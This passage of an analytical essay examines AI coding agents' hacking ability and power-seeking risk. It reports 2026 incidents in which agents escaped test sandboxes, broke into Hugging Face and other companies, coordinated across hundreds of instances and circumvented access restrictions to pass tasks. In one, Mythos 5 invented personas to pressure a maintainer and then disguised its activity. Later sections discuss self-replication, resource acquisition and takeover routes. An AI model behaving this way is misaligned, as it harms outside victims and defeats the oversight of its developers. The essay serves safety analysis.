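So far the consequences look milder than the warnings suggested. An October commentary, also titled *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model in more than a month of open availability. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence, but attackers don't announce which model they used, and a month is a short time to plan an intrusion, carry it out and have it investigated. The model is also hard to run, needing at least 217 GB according to the German report. That is far beyond an ordinary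 laptop but hardly an obstacle for a well-funded criminal group.

Open models also limit how long blocking can help. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they trailed closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and most recently by 4 to 7 months. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing their systems.

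The advice about securing systems is sound, and a head start of a few months over open models is also useful. Glasswing's partners found thousands of vulnerabilities while few others had a comparable model. But a head start helps only where somebody installs the patches. Devices that never get updates, such as neglected routers, will still be vulnerable when open models catch up.

### The skill stays in the model

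Even an effective classifier only restricts what users can obtain from a model and does not change the model's underlying ability. CAISI could measure American models' hacking ability by switching off these external safeguards, without retraining the models.

The same ability is therefore available to anyone who can run the model without the screening, including the developer's own staff, approved customers, and a thief who copies the weights. It is also available to the model itself when it works as an agent. A classifier can stop an agent's attack only if it monitors that agent's traffic, and a developer testing a new model on its own computers may have good reasons to leave the classifier off.

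## Cases in which AI agents gained access they were not given

In July 2026, OpenAI and AISI each tested models for hacking ability with the classifiers off, and in both tests agents attacked real systems outside the exercise. Anthropic found four similar incidents in its records. All these agents were told to hack something, so the cases show how an attack on a permitted target can spread to others. They are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when given an ordinary job, such as filling in a spreadsheet. A few cases from training and everyday use provide more direct evidence of that.

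### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in the company's closed test environment found a way onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had high-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker.

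OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which models must exploit known flaws. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of comparable size. The research model did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The agents used abilities from most stages of an attack. They collected login credentials that people had left exposed online, found and exploited previously unknown flaws, moved from machine to machine, and set up a channel for sending further instructions. They had to develop exploits to leave the test environment, but an agent that already had internet access could have used the exposed credentials without exploiting anything.

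In late June, agents took over an internal server for software packages. OpenAI shut it down on 5 July, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the replacement server and were reaching the internet again.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

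OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined in. Reluctance therefore held back few of the agents that knew about the attack, though at least one refused. METR found that the agents that joined recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, and took part partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

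OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without exploiting the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated judge would check their transcripts and reject a string obtained that way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about this judge. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the strings would have passed.

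METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that already had the strings had little use for an answer key. Under both explanations, the agents broke in to get a passing score.

The test pushed agents toward cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part.

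OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all at once. That describes this attack fairly, but it is only partly reassuring, because ordinary software work often includes tasks that can't be done as assigned, such as when a file is missing or a server is down, and customers value agents that don't give up easily.

METR's investigation has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents being studied had faked commands, and METR may have missed subtler fakes. METR could not question the main model, and the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

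Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, argues that the attack should not have surprised anyone who followed hacking tests. Both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could already consistently take over AISI's simulated company network. The security company Irregular had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found new vulnerabilities in widely used software while attempting one of its tests. The argument benefits from hindsight, but these results came before the attack.

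Epoch AI addresses only what the models could do and treats their choice to attack as a separate matter. It may also understate what was new. If a group of agents can achieve things that none of them could alone, scores from agents working alone will underestimate what a thousand of them might do.

The case shows that models can carry out a long, real attack with nobody directing them. But it's unclear how much of that ability came from programming skill, because no similar model with different training was given the same test.

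### Fake reviewers in a British test

AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. They did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet because, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately left it open so that agents could download tools.

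In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The model researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

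The mix of skills was quite different from the one at Hugging Face. Writing a believable contribution to someone else's project takes everyday engineering, but the plan failed at the next step, which was to deceive a stranger into approving it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts may overstate the difference between the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

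The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and the classifiers were disabled. AISI's explanation partly supports this view. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as though they could complete the task only by going beyond its scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had everything they needed. Disabling a classifier removes a barrier to deceiving people but doesn't explain why a model would do so.

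Explicit limits might help a good deal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get. We can't judge from these experiments how well the instructions would work on a much harder task or against a group of persuasive peers.

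### Whether the agents thought it was real

Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, AISI allowed internet access on purpose, and Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident. In Meta's case, a model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

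An agent accidentally connected to the internet may attack a real company without meaning any harm if it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) considers this possibility in Anthropic's own four cases. In each case, the prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model also broke into real systems, but stopped as soon as it realized they were real.

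Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements at face value, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later reran the model from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence about whether the internet was real. Clearer evidence that it was real barely changed what the model did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore explains much less of its behavior than Anthropic had assumed.

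Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This mistake should be easier to prevent than the one Mythos 5 made, because clearly stating the permitted targets would address it.

Two reports in October examined the British incident again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that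 an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 varied scenarios to measure how often a model with a hacking task attacks somebody unrelated to the task. A model that decides the people in these scenarios are simulated is right, but a habit of deciding on poor grounds that nobody will get hurt is still dangerous. Mythos 5 decided on similarly poor grounds that real people were simulated.

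Models of similar skill differ a lot in how often they attack outsiders. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Opus 5 programs about as well as Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 is newer and stronger than Mythos 5, so weaker programming is not a good explanation for their lower rates. Anthropic suspects that changes in training helped.

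AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

### Agents with ordinary work

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its training records for earlier signs of the same behavior. It found agents that had sought unauthorized access during tasks unrelated to security.

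| Task | Obstacle | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a spreadsheet | Linked files were online, and the agent had no internet access | Tried to break into the package server to get online, and failed |
| Work with a protein database file | The file was missing | Used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it |
| Publish a post with a set time | The website had no control for setting the time | Gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time |
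| Recreate a software library | The original was hidden | Exploited a flaw in the setup and copied the original |

These cases did very little damage, but they are better evidence than the break-in of what coding agents might do at work. Nobody had asked for an attack. When a security boundary blocked the agents from finishing a task, they treated it as another bug to fix. In the library case, the agent used hacking to complete an ordinary software engineering task.

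Training then made this behavior more likely. The agent that copied the library and the one that changed the time both earned a reward, so training them to program also taught them that getting around restrictions works. OpenAI found that this kind of infrastructure probing increased during one of the training runs for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A developer can therefore leave every hacking task out of training and still give a model some practice at hacking, if the programming tasks have flaws the model can exploit.

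But all four cases come from training, where tasks are often broken and only the score counts. OpenAI selected the cases as illustrations and says it fixes faulty tasks when it finds them. The cases show that agents with ordinary tasks sometimes gain access they were not given, but not how often a customer's agent would.

ROME, a coding agent from a team linked to Alibaba, is the best-known case of an agent taking computing power for a purpose nobody gave it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. The team traced the traffic to ROME, which had opened an unapproved connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked it to do either.

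Mining is stranger than the actions in the table because it doesn't obviously help with any programming task. The developers attribute it to side effects of reinforcement learning. Their published account is good evidence that a coding agent can divert hardware. It is too short to tell whether the agent had any use for the money, so it is weak evidence that the agent wanted to become richer.

In a milder case, an intermediate version of Opus 5 lost its login to a system during routine use and guessed common passwords to try to get back in. Anthropic found circumvention like this in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored.

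That rate is low, but up to 100 cases per million completions is still a lot for a widely used model. Most completions involve no access restriction, so the rate among agents that encounter one must be higher. Guessing a common password takes almost no hacking skill. The case shows a willingness to bypass restrictions, and removing the model's ability to develop exploits would not have prevented it.

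Severe cases seem to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security, and found nothing as serious as its four incidents. The scan's first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that broke into something inside the company's own network. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four.

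### Getting money, machines and copies

An AI that tried to keep running without its developer's permission would need to do more than break into other people's computers. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, divides the problem into four parts: the model must obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, install itself on new machines, and stay there. Its 20 groups of tasks test these steps separately, in controlled settings.

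The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when given the hardest version of each. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and get past simple security to copy out model weights. They struggled to pass bank-style identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. In December 2025, AISI reported that two newer models succeeded at more than 60% of its replication tests, but thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to work.

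Passing many separate steps is much easier than completing them all in a row. The tests also include instructions on what to do, so they measure a model's ability but provide no evidence that it would try without being told.

In the incidents of July 2026, agents took some of these steps outside the laboratory, though none was trying to copy itself. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to register the address. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, but both attempts failed. It then found a free email service that required no phone number.

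AI agents can also use hacking to get computing power without money or identity papers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a server they had taken over, rather than rented, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was already paying for. On 19 July, other agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research computers and set up new internet-facing services in its cloud account. A cloud company's identity check stops an agent from opening an account but not from breaking into somebody else's. RepliBench's results on identity checks may therefore be less reassuring for models that are good at hacking.

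The July agents were better at keeping their access than the 2025 tests would suggest, partly because they left things for each other. The agents that took control on 19 July ran on a different research model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack. They recovered keys and code left over from earlier activity and used them to make themselves administrators again. They could create new credentials at any time, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running.

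The agents ran scripts on other people's machines, but they still depended on models running on OpenAI's machines. When a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, the attack lost every central coordinator that METR had identified, and activity dropped sharply. Responders later deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped running the research model altogether.

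To escape that kind of shutdown, a model would have to copy its weights to another computer. A leading model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the code and credentials that the agents took from Hugging Face, and such a large transfer is easier to notice. The model would then need powerful hardware that nobody was monitoring. A script left on a hijacked server needs no large transfer or powerful hardware, which is one reason why agents can already leave such scripts but have not yet copied their own weights to another computer outside a test.

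## What follows for AI that might seek power

Well before any AI agent broke into a real company, philosophers argued that a capable AI might seek power, meaning resources, access or influence that nobody intended it to have. Computing power and money help with almost any goal, so an AI could pursue them without valuing them for their own sake. Carlsmith (2021) gives an example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, from an OpenAI experiment in which simulated teams played hide and seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take blocks and ramps and lock them in place because controlling these objects helped them win.

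Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking, breaking out of a contained environment, getting money or extra computing resources, and making backup copies. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names hacking as one of six abilities that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on these abilities, says an AI could use hacking for "stealing hardware, money and infrastructure" and for escaping human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Nothing published suggests that a current model hacks that well, so an argument about today's models has to use a much lower standard.

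Both writers also sort the possible safeguards. Carlsmith considers controlling an AI's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances, meaning the options and incentives it faces. Bostrom, according to *Superintelligence 13*, separates "capability control" from "motivation selection". Neither made coding skill the center of the case, but applied to coding models their reasoning gives this argument:

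1. Companies will build AI that is very good at coding, because it pays.
2. Such an AI will be able to hack.
3. Hacking can get it computing power, money, credentials or copies of itself.
4. So safety can't rest on the AI being unable to take these things. It has to rest on what the AI wants and where it runs.

### Building a programmer and getting a hacker

Companies already sell strong coding models, so the first claim needs little defense. Carlsmith does note a commercial reason for caution, since the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion in direct costs alone. But fear of such losses gives a company a much stronger reason to make its coding model behave well than to avoid building one.

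Carlsmith also considers building narrower systems. An AI that is good at one kind of science but bad at hacking seems much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer. A coding model is a harder case because hacking is so close to the software engineering skill it is built to provide.

The ability to find security flaws comes with coding skill, but the ability to exploit them varies more between models. Developers still can't assume that a strong coding model will be weak at exploitation. Opus 5 is an example of one that wasn't.

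If AI is bad at exploiting software vulnerabilities, that would also protect less against a power-seeking AI than against a criminal using AI. A criminal usually has to break into a network, while a coding agent often starts inside one, with a command line and somebody's credentials. From there, it can use overly broad permissions and passwords left in files to gain much more access without any exploit.

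Carlsmith adds that absolute skill isn't enough, because the AI has to beat the defenses of its own time. GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox but not Chrome on a similar budget. The safest claim is therefore that a coding AI will be able to break into some of the systems it can reach, especially neglected ones.

### What a break-in does not provide

Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". Access to someone else's computer leaves a lot undone.

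An AI that wanted to run copies of itself would need suitable chips. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes up 640 GB, which would fill eight data-center chips of 80 GB each and leave no memory for running the model. The smallest compressed version needs about a third of that. A hijacked router or office laptop could not run a copy, and a thousand laptops would do little better because the connections between them are so slow.

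An agent running on an open model such as GLM-5.3 would not need to steal its weights, because it could download another copy. An agent running on a closed model could also download GLM-5.3 to carry on its work elsewhere, but GLM-5.3 is a different model and might not pursue the same goal.

Computing power also affects how well an AI hacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. An AI that stole computing power could use it to hack better and steal more. At first, though, an AI with only a little stolen computing power would be a worse hacker than the same model in its developer's data center.

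Large amounts of computing power are hard to use unnoticed. Most suitable chips are in data centers, where whoever pays for them may ask what they are being used for. Carlsmith treats secrecy as a separate requirement, partly because big projects need infrastructure that other people can see.

Renting machines avoids some of these problems but costs money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes how an agent could pay for virtual machines in cryptocurrency and install copies of itself on them. But a wallet is useless without money in it, and Mythos 5 failed to get any in AISI's July test. The paper therefore goes too far in calling access to cryptocurrency "virtually synonymous" with the ability to gain resources.

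Human criminals don't do everything themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes an underground economy of access brokers, payment channels and markets for cyber weapons, and no single task limits most of this economy. An AI with money could in principle pay others for what it couldn't do itself, but it would still have to find sellers and pay them without drawing attention.

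Lasting control is the hardest thing to get. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky grants that people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for AIs. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that many AIs are working together against humanity, and concludes that they would need a headquarters, meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. Human allies, recruited through promises, deception or threats, might rent it for them, and hacking plays only a small part in that route.

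Hacking matters much more in Karnofsky's other route, in which the AIs never leave the servers of the company that runs them. They find security holes in those servers and exploit these to make the machines appear to be doing normal work while the AIs use them for their own ends. This would give them chips and electricity at once, at the company's expense. OpenAI's agents got a small part of the way in July, when they took administrator control of some of the company's research computers, but they did not stay hidden.

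Hacking can therefore get an AI credentials and borrowed computing power fairly easily, but money and a lasting, independent copy of itself are harder to get. These obstacles give developers some reassurance for now, but they depend on how scarce chips are and how closely people monitor them, which developers can't control outside their own buildings.

### Whether defenders can fix the flaws first

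The same models that could attack software can also help defenders find its flaws. If defenders fix enough of these flaws before anyone attacks, a power-seeking AI will have little to exploit, however skilled it is. Project Glasswing is the largest public trial of this idea.

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

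Vulnerabilities in open source software, which Anthropic scans separately, have been fixed much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic last updated the count on 2 November.

| Open source vulnerabilities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
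| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, while the number without one tripled. Even if every known patch had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them describe no real vulnerability.

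People are the bottleneck at almost every stage. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code did better, using Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks after Anthropic launched a product for this purpose.

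Some security experts doubt the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but saw "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. The company's reason is that publishing a flaw before people have installed the patch would help attackers. Waiting until then is standard practice, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the claims.

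Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked what Anthropic had published after about five months. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The dashboard also listed 421 patched findings, but the detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, still considers AI tools very valuable for finding bugs. His comparison mainly suggests that people should not take the partners' total of "10,000 serious vulnerabilities" too literally, though more than 5,000 would remain if that total were inflated as much as Claude's severity ratings.

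A published patch also protects only those who install it. In a 2024 survey of 150 organizations running industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, just 15% applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half said they lacked staff or expertise, and about as many worried about interrupting operations. IAPS also reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure may exaggerate the fall, because it can't yet include flaws disclosed this spring that attackers might take a year to exploit. But even several weeks is shorter than the quarterly patching schedule many plants follow. Patching this slowly can also use up the few months' lead that AISI found closed models have over open ones.

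The defensive reply is more convincing for an AI developer's own network than for the world's software. The developer owns the systems, has the strongest models and doesn't need a volunteer's permission to install a fix. This is also the network where a power-seeking AI would start. Still, blocking the known weaknesses did not contain OpenAI's agents in July.

### Teaching AI to hack for defense

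Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to do more than find and fix flaws. They argue that a list of flaws doesn't show how an attack will unfold, and that only an AI that can carry out attacks will show which weaknesses an attacker would use. Human penetration testers already carry out such attacks, but they are too few and too expensive to test everything that AI agents could attack.

Zhuo and colleagues propose building better tests that cover whole attacks, and training agents to find new flaws in real software instead of following a fixed procedure. They would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges and pass what the agents learn to other agents that can only defend. Mythos Preview's partners found that working exploits helped them decide which bugs to fix first, which gives the idea some support.

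One weak point in the proposal is confinement. Agents broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment while doing the kind of work that Zhuo and colleagues recommend. A range for trained attackers would have to be much harder to escape, and an audit afterward would come too late for anyone the agents had attacked.

Zhuo and colleagues' own objection to data filtering also applies to an agent meant only to defend. An agent good enough to find and fix difficult flaws could probably work out how to exploit many of them, so "defensive-only" would describe its job more than its abilities. It might still be less skilled at exploits than its teacher, which would be of some benefit.

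The case for training AI to hack still holds despite these problems. If criminals can get hacking agents anyway, defenders who refuse to build them lose a useful tool and gain little safety. But because of these problems, each new attacking agent needs the same precautions a company would take with any model that might misbehave.

### Dishonest users and disobedient models

An attack by an AI model can look the same to the victim whether a person used the model to attack or the model attacked somebody its user never meant to harm. IAPS describes a case of the first kind, in which a lone attacker reportedly used AI in early 2026 against nine Mexican government organizations, taking over hundreds of internal servers in under two months. In another such case, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation.

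A person who uses a model to hack supplies much of what a model acting alone would lack, such as money, a legal identity, somewhere to run the software and a way to spend the proceeds. For now, this makes misuse the more practical threat. But a model acting alone may have the advantage of already holding credentials for the network it targets.

Trusted access deals only with misuse. Checking who a customer is and why they want a hacking model gives no information about what the model will do once it is running. Approved customers may get fewer safeguards, as security professionals do through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Any sensible vetting scheme would have approved AISI and OpenAI, and the most serious incidents of July 2026 happened in their tests.

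To prevent a model from attacking on its own, a developer has to influence what the model is trying to do. Carlsmith explains that this is difficult because training usually rewards a stand-in for what people want, and a clever system may find ways to satisfy only the stand-in. One AI earned points in a boat race for hitting blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks forever. Similarly, the OpenAI agents earned rewards in training by getting around restrictions.

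Carlsmith considers whether short-term goals would be safer, since an AI that cares only about finishing today's task has less reason to build up power for next year, but warns that even a short time can be enough to do a lot of harm. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that this protection is limited, because the agents took over another company's machines just to pass a test.

### Limits on deployment and institutions that can recover

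Some people think that what a model can do matters less than where it runs and how well society recovers from attacks. Carlsmith illustrates the importance of where a model runs with a contractor called Bob, who mainly wants money for himself. The client doesn't have to make Bob loyal or incapable of stealing, because it pays him for his work, gives him no access to the company bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft.

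A company can limit a coding agent's access in much the same way. An agent that repairs a website doesn't need the payroll password, and one that edits a spreadsheet may not need the internet. These limits work especially well against break-ins that involve no software flaw, and they don't depend on developers finding a way to separate coding skill from hacking skill.

But Carlsmith points out that Bob's abilities matter a lot here. If Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the bank account without the client ever knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would discourage him less. Hacking skill therefore both weakens controls on where an AI runs and makes the AI more dangerous if those controls fail, which few other skills do. This is a problem for the argument's conclusion that developers should rely partly on such controls.

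Strict isolation also makes a coding agent less useful, because programming routinely involves downloading libraries and reading documentation online. Companies will therefore be tempted to give their agents internet access, particularly when a competitor's agent has fewer restrictions and finishes sooner.

People who put their hopes in institutions often doubt that intelligence brings power as directly as Bostrom suggests. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a human to a human and a mouse. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't run the world. Similarly, people who control the buildings, the electricity and the courts could stop an AI that is excellent at breaking into computers.

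Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and doesn't think that power-seeking AI would necessarily succeed. A lab might notice a model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the model down. Larger incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Societies do sometimes limit their use of a profitable technology after it frightens them. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped persuade countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear plants than they otherwise might have.

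IAPS recommends more immediate steps. It wants governments to pay people for finding flaws in open source software and maintainers for fixing them, as a German program does, and to support the organizations that respond to attacks. It also proposes a version of Glasswing for makers of industrial equipment, whom the original seems to have left out. The Lawfare commentary also puts securing systems ahead of guardrails and export bans.

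Carlsmith's main worry about relying on recovery is that people can see a danger clearly and still fail to act, as they have with climate change. People may also respond to a visible failure with only a superficial fix. Punishing a model for lying could teach it to avoid just the lies that people detect, and more capable models will be better at judging which lies those are. If incidents fell after such a fix, it would be hard to tell whether the models had become safer or better at hiding misbehavior.

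Resilience also improves more slowly than AI does, because hospitals and power companies replace equipment over many years, while new models come out every few months. But money spent on resilience is unlikely to be wasted, because a hospital that installs patches quickly and limits what each account can do is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a person using a model or a model acting alone.
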